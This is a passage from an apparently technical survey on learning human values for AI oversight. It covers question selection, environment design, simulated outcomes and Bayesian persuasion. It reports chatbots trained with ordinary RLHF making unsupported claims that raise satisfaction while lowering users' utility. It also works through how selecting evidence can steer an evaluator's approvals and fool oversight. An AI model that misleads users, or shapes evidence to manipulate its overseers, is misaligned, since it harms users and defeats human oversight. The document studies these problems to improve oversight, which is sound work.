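The paper illustrates how many questions the greedy rule can save with an example of d separate comparisons, each with its own unknown weight. The difference is 1 in every comparison except one, where it is a small number ε. A method based on G-optimality cycles through all the comparisons until it has resolved this harder one, which takes on the order of d/ε² questions. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

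They also prove a more general guarantee for a second algorithm. With high probability, it gets the direction of every preference right, and the leading term in the number of questions it asks is close to the minimum any such method needs, unless some choices are nearly certain. But the algorithm has to ask all of its selected questions again at the end, because the guarantee relies on a statistical bound that holds only for questions that don't depend on earlier answers.

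Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human preferences already collected by the AI company Anthropic. Training on the data it selected gave more accurate predictions of unseen preferences than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design started well but then stopped improving, while asking about the closest calls started slowly and caught up. They trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the test was close to the conditions the theory assumes.

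### Results with language models

Results from training whole language models are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. Like the clip selection that Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017, it gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

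The one useful exception came when Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some of the runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one AI judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger small models. The study tested only one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied all the labels. Human labels cost more, so the extra computing time would matter less with human judges, but in these experiments active selection saved few labels to offset it.

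Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got much better results by looking for large gaps in quality. They generated answers with 30 language models and compared nine ways of choosing pairs. Two new methods favoured pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. After DPO, these raised the average benchmark score by 0.127 and 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.016 for the pairs with the greatest uncertainty. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the new methods beat random selection with 60,000. A likely reason for the contrast with Oh and colleagues is that they took all their candidate answers from the model they were training, which left less variety to choose from.

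For an overseer who wants to learn values, the more relevant test is how well the comparisons train a reward model. The differences were smaller on this test. The two new methods improved the score by 0.312 and 0.339, compared with 0.297 for maximum uncertainty and 0.278 for random selection, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was therefore about as good as random selection for training the reward model, although it was poor for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with DPO also uses the two answers as examples of what to write and what to avoid, and a pair can be a good example without revealing much about anyone's values. In this study too, the labels came from an AI judge.

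Selecting pairs can also distort the values that a reward model learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study the common practice of generating N answers, picking the best and pairing it with a rejected one. They assume a judge who always identifies the best answer. In the version easiest to analyse, where the rejected answer comes from a separate draw, the reward model learns the right order. But their formula implies that, when there are many possible answers, the difference between the rewards it learns for two of them is about (N − 1) times the logarithm of the ratio of their percentile ranks. For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, that is 0.6 if N is 2 and 4.1 if N is 8. The evaluators' values are the same in both cases, but an overseer who took these numbers literally would conclude that evaluators prefer the better answer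 64% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

This happens because the pair depends on the judge's answer. The judge picks the winner first, and the overseer then treats that winner as one side of an ordinary comparison. A Bayesian overseer can choose the next question based on earlier answers without this problem, because each new answer still follows the assumed choice formula.

Pukdee and colleagues also find that a larger N widens the gaps but leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

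### From choosing pairs to choosing displays

None of these studies varies what evaluators see about a given pair, but their calculations apply to that problem if the overseer has a belief model. The feature differences, z, become the differences the evaluator believes exist, and the same two runs shown in three ways count as three possible questions. D-optimality, G-optimality and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule can then score each question. The guarantees hold only if the belief model is right, which is a demanding condition that isn't needed when evaluators read two short answers in full.

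The closest existing method chooses comparisons and annotators together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models in which each annotator has a consistency parameter that multiplies the difference in return in the logistic formula. Giving each display such a parameter, with a low value for a long log, would misrepresent the log in the three-display example. Low consistency pulls all choices towards 50%, but the log leaves the choice under a at 90% and changes only the choice under b. An evaluator who misses the deletion still chooses quite consistently between the runs they think they saw.

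### Questions people can answer

A display can have a high expected information gain but be too tiring to use. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, address this problem for questionnaires that ask people to pick their favourite from a list. A longer list can reveal more, but people are less likely to answer. They therefore multiply the expected information gain by the probability of getting a response, which they estimate from how often people have answered questions of the same length. A question expected to yield 0.5 bits that 90% of people answer then scores 0.45, higher than the 0.36 for a question expected to yield 0.9 bits that only 40% answer.

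Fukuda and Inoue tested the method only in simulations, and the method treats a missing answer as uninformative. The bigger problem for an overseer is that paid evaluators will usually answer even if they could not make sense of the evidence. The difficulty of the evidence then affects the quality of their answers but does not show up in the response rate, so the overseer would have to include it in the choice probabilities, as in the example of the long log.

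Expected information gain also leaves out the evaluator's time. If the note takes two minutes to read and judge and the log takes ten, the note yields 0.27 bits a minute and the log about 0.015. Measuring per minute instead of per judgement raises the ratio between them from less than 4 to 18.

How much a judgement reveals also depends on the form of the answer. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people judge text summaries and image colours with one of six interfaces. They recommend letting people rank several options and mark how far apart they are. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking could provide up to 4.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a choice between two. The real gain would be smaller because people are unsure of some positions, and Ou and colleagues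 warn that longer lists add to the workload. Their interfaces also include an "I don't know" button, which would let evaluators report that a display did not give them enough information.

### Designing for a model that may be wrong

All these scores depend on the overseer's assumptions about how evaluators respond. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the design problem as a game against an opponent who may change the assumed model, within a fixed budget, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The solution combines a more cautious version of expected information gain with a more cautious way to learn from the results, in which the experimenter raises the probability of each observed answer to a power α, between 0 and 1, before applying Bayes' rule. An α near 1 means the experimenter trusts the model almost fully, while an α near 0 means they learn almost nothing. Abdulsamad and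 colleagues leave the choice of α to the experimenter's judgement.

In the three-display example, setting α to 0.5 lowers the note's score from 0.531 to 0.322 bits. After seeing a choice of A, an overseer who wrongly assumes that everyone notices the deletion in the log now assigns a probability of 75% to a, instead of 90%. The new estimate is closer to the correct 64%.

Over many judgements, though, the cautious rule doesn't help this overseer. If b is true, the choices of A and B still cancel out, because the rule weakens both equally. The rule also gives the log the same 0.322 bits as the note. It discounts the whole model, when the only doubtful part is whether people read the log.

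An overseer with that specific doubt can add the noticing rate to the model as another unknown. Rainforth and colleagues recommend updating beliefs about such unknowns along with the others. To estimate the rate, the overseer could take a fault that any evaluator would object to and add it to the faster run's log. With the same choice probabilities as before, evaluators would choose that run 10% of the time if they always noticed the fault and 90% of the time if they never did. If they choose it 50% of the time, they are missing the fault in half the cases.

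## Hypothetical cases and simulated outcomes

An overseer can show evaluators something that never happened, for example by adding an invented fault to a log to measure how often they notice it. Invented events can also reveal values that real behaviour leaves hidden. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example has only ever deleted worthless files. No matter how many of its runs evaluators judge, the overseer won't learn how much they would mind losing a file that someone needed.

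The overseer could run the agent on a machine where one of the old files is the only copy of someone's thesis. This changes the environment, but the agent's behaviour is still real. The overseer could instead invent a run in which the agent deletes the thesis and makes the program ten times faster. Or the overseer could keep a real run and simulate its consequences, such as the owner looking for a deleted file a month later. If accurate, the simulation may help the evaluator judge what the agent did.

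### Changing the environment

The strongest theoretical result about altered environments comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from the behaviour of an agent, such as a person or a mouse in a maze, rather than from anyone's judgements. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how much an experimenter gains by choosing the agent's environments.

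Behaviour can leave rewards undetermined for two reasons. First, adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no decision in any environment, so no experiment could detect the difference and an experimenter can safely ignore it. Second, and more seriously, the behaviour seen so far may fit several sets of rewards that would lead to different decisions in other environments.

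Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Watching it in this maze forever would not show which is true, but moving the walls can. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20%, the discount Amin and Singh use in their experiments, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about 21%.

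Their main theorem lets the experimenter build any environment on a fixed set of d states. The procedure is a binary search:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choices eliminate half of the candidates for the best state. Repeat until one is left, then find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying and a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α.
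3. Raise α if the agent gambles and lower it if the agent stays, until the two options are about equally good. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the state's reward is then 1 − α.

A single environment can include all the pairs or all the gambles, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the desired precision. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 10 environments are needed to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles. Apart from rounding, the rewards can be recovered from these 27 environments as fully as is theoretically possible.

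The number is small because the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state of each environment. The same procedure takes about 9,000 individual choices, and evaluators who give one judgement per display would have to supply all of them. The proof also assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, but a single careless answer can send a binary search into the wrong half. The reason for changing the environment therefore still applies when an overseer relies on human judgements, but the logarithmic bound does not.

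Experimenters can usually make only some changes to an environment. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for working within this limit, which picks the environment that will rule out the largest volume of possible rewards even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They prove that the rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Without further mazes, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 for some square.

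*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) chooses environments by regret, to avoid demonstrations that make no difference to any decision. For each candidate environment, the method finds the policy that does best on average under current beliefs about the rewards, then calculates how far that policy is expected to fall short of one based on the true rewards. An expert then gives a demonstration in the environment with the largest expected shortfall. Impossible environments score low because no policy could do well in them. In the paper's illustration, the expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Demonstrations in a single maze would reveal only one goal, but demonstrations in three chosen mazes revealed all the goals and most of the lava.

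Both of these methods learn from demonstrations, whereas *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies environment design to judgements. Its program generates a setting, such as a street network with different road surfaces, and samples several sets of values that the evaluator might have. It plans the best route for each set and picks the two routes whose comparison has the highest expected information gain. An outer search then varies the setting to raise the gain further. Because each route is best under one hypothesis about the evaluator's values, the two differ in a way that matters to the robot's behaviour.

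Tung and colleagues tested this on 25 people, who made six comparisons per task. For a robot carrying coffee across a table, the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97 with the designed comparisons and 0.75 with random routes in random settings, though that difference was not statistically significant. For a delivery robot, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.57. People also found the designed comparisons easier, rating them 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random ones.

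The random routes had done well on the delivery task in simulation, where programs stood in for the evaluators. A program can compute its preference from the route's features even when a person would find the comparison confusing, so tests with simulated evaluators overstate how well strange questions work. In the human study, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study shows how well the method recovers an assigned preference. People may be slower or less consistent when they have to work out what they want.

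### Inventing the behaviour

Even in a changed environment, the overseer can evaluate only what some agent would do there. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) removed that limit in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* with a method called ReQueST. They motivate it with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can divert the train from a track with several people on it to a track with one. A driver who wants to minimize deaths and a driver who refuses to redirect harm onto anyone would act the same in most situations, such as when the other track is empty. The two drivers would act differently only when both tracks have people on them and the current track has more. That case almost never arises in real driving, so an overseer who wants to tell them apart has to invent it.

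ReQueST works in four steps:

1. Collect behaviour from the training environment, for example by acting at random, and train a simulator on it.
2. Construct trajectories with the simulator and ask the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Train several reward models on the labels, use them to construct new trajectories, and repeat until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
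4. Deploy an agent that plans its actions with the simulator and the averaged reward models.

Each round of questions uses four objectives to select trajectories. The first is disagreement among the reward models. The second is high predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour that the models wrongly rate as good before an agent can exploit the error. The third is low predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe behaviour that ordinary data often lack. The fourth is novelty, meaning distance from everything the user has already labelled.

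For each objective J, the program constructs the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the simulator and λ is the weight on realism. To be worth asking about, a trajectory that is 1,000 times less likely than another has to score at least 6.9λ higher on J. When λ is 0, likelihood doesn't count, and the trajectory can include events that could never happen.

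In the best-known test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. During training it started in a corner far from the trap, but in the final test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions without the agent visiting any, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Methods that queried the user only about behaviour from the training environment recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The search for high predicted reward also exposed an error early on. The reward models had learned that positions improved towards the upper right, and they wrongly extrapolated this past the goal. The first queries from this search were positions in the far corner, which the user labelled neutral.

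The users in this test were programs that always gave the correct label, and the researchers chose the task as a sanity check in which they expected unrealistic queries to work better. Each query was a jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, much further than the agent could move in one step. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods.

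Realism mattered more in a car racing game. The program produced incomprehensible trajectories even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a real situation and restrict how it could continue. Fully realistic queries worked best in this game, while an intermediate λ worked best for recognising handwritten digits. The most useful objective also varied by task. In the racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries hurt results most, but on the map only the uncertainty queries made a difference.

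Three years later, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good the situation was from moment to moment.

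Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were the contractors' own mistakes while exploring. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. The standard agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the contractors' falls from the simulator's data, the finished agent was about as safe as before, apparently because low scores for positions near the edge were enough to teach it to avoid falling.

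The agent did much worse when the contractors' answers were labels (good, unsafe or neutral) instead of curves. It barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 simulated clips showed an apple being eaten. Curves were informative even when nothing decisive happened in a clip. But the contractors were told to score the distance to the nearest apple, so this study also recovered values that the contractors had been assigned.

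Rahtz and colleagues state that the method requires evaluators to recognise danger when they see it. Evaluators may fail to do so if a future system tampers with something in a way that looks harmless. It also helps if danger develops gradually, which doesn't happen when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go.

More recent work tries to get the same information from fewer questions. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) generate varied comparisons from a simulator that the robot already needs for planning. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) consider settings such as intensive care, where nobody can experiment and the overseer has only past records. Their program identifies which policies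 could still be the best, simulates the two whose comparison is most uncertain, and has the overseer choose the better result. It avoids behaviour with too few records to support a simulation.

On a simulated sepsis task, this method needed 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best score on a 100-point scale. Asking about the most uncertain pairs of recorded trajectories took 642 comparisons, and a method that could act in the real environment needed 75. Another advantage of invented cases in medicine is that experts can judge them without seeing any patient's records.

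Pace and colleagues also show that a less accurate simulator increases the number of comparisons needed. If ε is the shortfall the overseer will accept and ε_T is the part due to simulator errors, the number grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². When ε is 20 points, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of comparisons. When ε_T reaches 20, the guarantee disappears, because more questions about values can't correct wrong predictions of what actions do.

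### Simulating the consequences

In the methods above, evaluators judge behaviour they can see from beginning to end, but much of the value of advice depends on what happens after the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF rewards an AI for making people optimistic, because they rate the advice before they see its results. They propose simulating what the user does next and how it turns out before asking for feedback. The problem resembles deceptive inflation, except that the evaluator is wrong about the future rather than about what the AI has done.

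A conversation with an AI can be valued in two ways. The foresight value is the user's expected utility given what the user believes after talking to the AI. The hindsight value is the user's expected utility according to a simulator that has not read the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The listing for the cheapest set doesn't give the resolution, and 30% of such sets have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K, the customer buys it and is 95% sure that the choice is good. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Feedback based on foresight therefore favors the unsupported claim over the honest answer, and feedback based on hindsight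 does the opposite.

The conversation still affects the hindsight value through the customer's decision to buy, as it should, but it must not affect the prediction of what arrives in the box. If the simulator's prompt included the chatbot's false claim, the simulator might treat it as fact and predict that an 8K television arrives, and the claim would earn a high score. Liang and colleagues prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

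The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case has three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the full details, which the customer has to ask for. The researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs for each task and set aside 10,000 of them for training. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, labeled the pairs and simulated the outcomes. True utility is −1 if the purchase lacks what the customer required and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid.

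In all three settings, ordinary RLHF raised satisfaction while utility fell. In the shopping task, one small model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a utility of −0.71. Training the same model instead on feedback given after a simulated outcome produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. An overseer who compared the two versions by satisfaction alone would have deployed the first, which usually misled its customers.

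The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two finished chatbots. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
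| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants saw the outcome of the advice, they could hardly tell the two chatbots apart, and their ratings of the chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF did not correlate significantly with true utility. These results are good evidence that people rate such advice more accurately once they know how it turned out. They are weaker evidence for training on human feedback about simulated outcomes, because a language model provided the training labels and the outcomes participants saw were correct.

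Liang and colleagues compared the model's preferences with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and the model agreed with the majority every time. But ten cases can't establish much, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

A simulated outcome is also evidence shown to evaluators, and it can omit relevant information. In the main version of the method, customers learn only about the item they bought. In one failure described in the paper, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer's purchase had adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that there was a cheaper option. A simulation that included the other models would have revealed it.

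### Errors in the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator do little harm, because the AI can't influence them. Some evidence supports this, since utility was 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, not much below the 0.18 with the larger model. Their theorem doesn't cover such mistakes, because it bounds only the error from ending the simulation too early.

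In the television example, the false claim still scores higher than the honest answer whenever the simulator puts the chance of 8K above 50%. If the simulator's estimate is 60% when the true chance is 30%, the false claim scores 0.20 and the honest answer scores 0. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator stops the chatbot from using it to push that estimate up to 95%. But training will still favour recommending any product that the simulator overrates, and the overseer won't be able to tell from the feedback.

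Simulating outcomes often means simulating people too, and the accuracy of these simulations varies widely. In the shopping task, the language model took the same action as human participants 95% of the time, but those customers had a single stated requirement, so there was little to guess. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports 61.6% accuracy in a harder case, where a language model tried to reproduce how individual buyers had responded in an earlier experiment. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes attempts to predict the judgements of particular evaluators from examples of their past ones. These predictions were right 48% of the time for harmlessness and 51% for helpfulness, compared with 45% and 50% for a model without the examples and 33% for random guesses. Simulated people seem to be most reliable when the overseer has already specified what they want, but there is also least to learn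 from them in those cases.

Even a reasonable simulation may add little to what the judge already knows. *Augur* (2026) tested whether AI systems made better decisions about product and policy changes when they could read a simulation of people's reactions. The average gain was 5.5 percentage points, just short of the 6-point success threshold set in advance. The simulation helped most when the title of the decision revealed little. Human evaluators may respond differently, which an overseer could test by giving half of them the simulation and checking both groups' decisions against known outcomes.

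### Stated and actual choices

People don't always do what they say they would do. For example, they often say they would pay more for something than they do when asked for the money, which economists call hypothetical bias. Most of the methods in this section depend on what people say. Liang and colleagues' participants earned $1.10 each and were not spending their own money on televisions, so even their decision to return a purchase was a stated choice.

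Inverse reinforcement learning avoids relying on hypothetical answers by observing real choices, but those choices have real consequences. That rules out the cases where hypotheticals are most useful, because it would be wrong to delete someone's thesis to learn how much they mind. For less serious choices, economists often tell people that one of their answers, drawn at random, will take effect. An overseer could do this with questions such as which of two code changes to adopt, then compare the answers with those of evaluators who know their answers will have no effect. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the hypothetical answers, at least on similar questions.

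### Judging a decision by its result

Knowing the result can also make people worse judges of a decision. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated a related effect, outcome bias, in 1988. People in their experiments rated the same medical decision more highly when they read that it had turned out well, although the doctor could not have known the outcome in advance.

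The experiments on hindsight simulation hardly test for this. The chatbot could see the product details, so when a customer ended up with the wrong television, the chatbot had usually said something false or left something out, and it was fair to blame the advice. When an agent has to act under real uncertainty, luck can make a careful decision end badly or a reckless one end well.

Averaging comparisons over many simulated outcomes can still favor the worse action, even if evaluators have no bias, because good and bad luck may not cancel out. Suppose a cautious action is always worth 1, while a risky one is worth 2 in 90% of cases and −20 in the other 10%. The risky action is worth −0.2 on average, which is 1.2 units less than the cautious one. If evaluators compare one simulated outcome of each action and follow the standard choice formula, they prefer the risky action 73% of the time when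 it goes well and almost never when it goes badly. Overall they choose it in 0.9 × 73%, or 66%, of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to these answers will score it about 0.65 units above the cautious action.

The ranking is backwards because a comparison doesn't record how bad a disaster is. An outcome of −20 counts as one loss, and so would an outcome of −5. If evaluators see both possible outcomes of the risky action with their probabilities and weigh them correctly, they choose that action only 23% of the time, and from this the overseer can infer the true difference of 1.2. Numerical ratings of single outcomes would also work in principle, but only on a scale that extends to −20. A five-point satisfaction scale, like a comparison, can't show how bad the disaster is.

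To guard against hindsight bias, the overseer can ask evaluators for two ratings. Evaluators first judge the decision on what the AI knew at the time, which is better evidence of whether it decided well. The overseer then reveals the outcome and asks how good it is, which is better evidence of what the evaluators value. If the second rating is much lower, like the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in the shopping study, the overseer can check the conversation for misleading claims.

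The overseer also has to pick simulated outcomes at random or show all of them. In the example, evaluators who see only the good result of the risky action choose that action 73% of the time, while those who see only the disaster almost never do. An overseer who decided which outcome to show could therefore get either verdict using only possible outcomes.

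## Information design: steering a verdict and learning an evaluator's values

An overseer who selects the evidence can steer an evaluator even if the evaluator knows how it was selected and allows for that. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their model, a sender chooses what evidence a receiver will get, and the receiver then acts on it. The sender commits to a selection rule in advance and can't falsify the results. The receiver knows the rule and what the sender wants, and updates correctly. In many cases, the sender can still get the action they want much more often than they would by disclosing everything.

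### Steering an evaluator who reasons correctly

The leading example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run and must report the full results to a judge. The same numbers can be applied to an evaluator who reviews a coding agent's programs. Suppose 30% of the programs are good and the rest are faulty. The evaluator can't tell which are good by reading them, and approves a program if the probability that it is good is at least 50%. The sender, perhaps the agent's developer, wants as many approvals as possible and chooses the tests whose results the evaluator will see.

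Without test results, the evaluator knows only that 30% of programs are good, and approves none. With tests that catch every fault, the evaluator approves 30% of programs. The sender gets the most approvals with weaker tests, which all the good programs and 3/7 of the faulty ones pass. Of every 100 programs, 30 good ones and 30 faulty ones pass. A program that passes has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for approval, so the evaluator approves all 60. The sender has made no false statement, and the evaluator knows exactly how weak the tests are.

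No choice of tests could win approval more than 60% of the time. The evaluator's belief before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. If the evaluator updates correctly, the posteriors must average to the prior, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Approval requires a posterior of at least 0.5, so an approval rate above 60% would push the average above 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some selection rule produces it, so the sender faces no other restriction.

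The evaluator gains nothing from the weak tests. Rejecting every program gives the right verdict on 70 out of 100. With the tests, the evaluator approves 30 faulty programs and is still right on 70.

### Finding the best selection rule

The sender can find the best rule by graphing their expected payoff against the evaluator's posterior. In the example, this payoff is 0 when the posterior is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or above. If a rule leads to one of two posteriors, the sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph.

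The lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph is called the concave closure, and its height at the prior is therefore the sender's highest possible payoff. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the posterior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the share of programs approved. The sender should aim for the posteriors at the two ends of the sloped line, 0 and 0.5.

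If the graph is concave, like a dome, no line between two of its points rises above it, so the sender cannot gain by showing evidence. If it is convex, like a bowl, the sender should disclose everything.

### Learning the evaluator's threshold

An overseer may care less about the verdict than about what it reveals about the evaluator's values. In the example, the evaluator's threshold of 50% reflects the value judgement that approving a faulty program is as bad as approving a good one is good. An evaluator who thinks the mistake is nine times as bad as the success is good would have a threshold of 90%.

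Suppose the overseer wants to learn the threshold and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The payoff is now the expected information gain about the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow don't study this payoff, so the example below illustrates their method but is not a published result.

At a posterior of μ, the evaluator approves if the threshold is μ or lower, which has probability μ. If evaluators apply their thresholds without error, an overseer who knew the threshold could predict the verdict with certainty. The gain is therefore the whole entropy of the verdict, h(μ), and the earlier formula for a choice between two options gives these results:

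- With no evidence beyond the prior, the posterior stays at 0.3. The gain is h(0.3) = 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.881 bits.
- With the persuasive tests, the posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. A verdict at 0.5 could go either way and yields 1 bit. At 0 practically everyone rejects, which yields nothing. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits.
- With full disclosure, the posterior is always 0 or 1. Everyone approves the good programs and rejects the faulty ones, whatever their threshold, so the gain is 0.

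Entropy is concave, so no selection rule can beat showing nothing, given this prior. The same assumptions also determine how good the verdicts are.

| What the evaluator sees | Information about the threshold | Programs approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prior | 0.881 bits | 30% | 58% |
| The persuasive tests | 0.6 bits | 30% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 0 bits | 30% | 100% |

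The approval rate is the same in every row because the sender's payoff is now a straight line. A sender who has no idea where the threshold lies can't gain from persuasion. If the sender learned each evaluator's threshold and chose the tests to match, the average approval rate would rise from 30% to 66%, even though the programs would be no better. Data about evaluators' values can therefore also be used to steer their verdicts, which is a reason to be careful about who can use the data.

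The ranking of the displays holds only for a single judgement. An evaluator who rejects a program without evidence has a threshold above 0.3 and would reject the next one too, so asking again in the same way would reveal nothing more. After that rejection, the persuasive tests are almost the best choice, yielding 0.518 bits, within 0.001 of the maximum.

The overseer can do better by changing the prior. If half the programs in a batch are good, and the evaluator knows this, a verdict without evidence yields a full bit about the evaluator's threshold. The next batch could be 25% or 75% good, depending on the verdict. Seven such questions would locate the threshold to within 1%, if every answer is careful. The overseer could also ask evaluators how sure they need to be before approving something, which may be the quickest method if people can answer accurately.

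### When the feature has to be shown

Withholding evidence works in this example because the unknown is how the evaluator weighs two kinds of mistake, and this weighting affects the verdict only when the evaluator risks making one. If the unknown is how much a feature of the work matters, evaluators have to see the feature or at least suspect it is there. In the earlier comparison of two runs, judgements based on the speeds alone gave no information about how much people minded the deleted files.

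The same method shows how the ranking changes. Suppose 30% of runs delete a file. An evaluator who approves a run gains 1, minus w if the run deleted a file. The overseer considers every w from 0 to 2 equally likely. An evaluator who thinks a deletion has probability q therefore approves the run if q × w is at most 1.

Without evidence, q is 0.3, so the expected loss is never above 0.6, everyone approves, and the overseer learns nothing. With full disclosure, everyone approves the clean runs, but only half of evaluators approve a run with a deletion. Each verdict on a run with a deletion therefore yields 1 bit, for an average of 0.3 bits over all runs. The best selection rule raises the average slightly, to 0.37 bits. It gives a warning for every deletion and for about one clean run in six, so evaluators see more warnings and still take them seriously. But an overseer who can choose the cases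 can simply pick runs with a deletion and show evaluators the deletion, which yields 1 bit per verdict.

### Keeping learning apart from deciding

In the threshold example, the display that is best for learning an evaluator's threshold is the worst for deciding which programs to use. An evaluator with a threshold of 20% who sees no evidence will approve all 100 programs, including the 70 faulty ones. An overseer who wants to learn thresholds may therefore need separate cases in which the verdict has no effect, such as invented programs or old ones whose faults are already known. When the verdict does take effect, the evaluator should see the evidence that leads to the best decision.

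Mixing the two purposes also makes abuse harder to detect. An overseer who wants approvals could withhold test results and claim this was necessary to learn the evaluator's values. If the overseer may withhold evidence only in cases where the verdict doesn't count, they can't use that excuse.

As a compromise, the overseer could collect two verdicts on the same program, one before the evaluator sees the test results and one after, and act only on the later one. The early verdict yields the 0.881 bits, and the later one can be fully informed. But evaluators may think less carefully about a verdict that doesn't count, and they may be reluctant to change their minds. The overseer could test for this reluctance by having some evaluators give only the later verdict.

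Learning and deciding don't always conflict. In the deletion example, an evaluator who sees the deletion makes a better decision and also reveals more about w.

### When the AI is the sender

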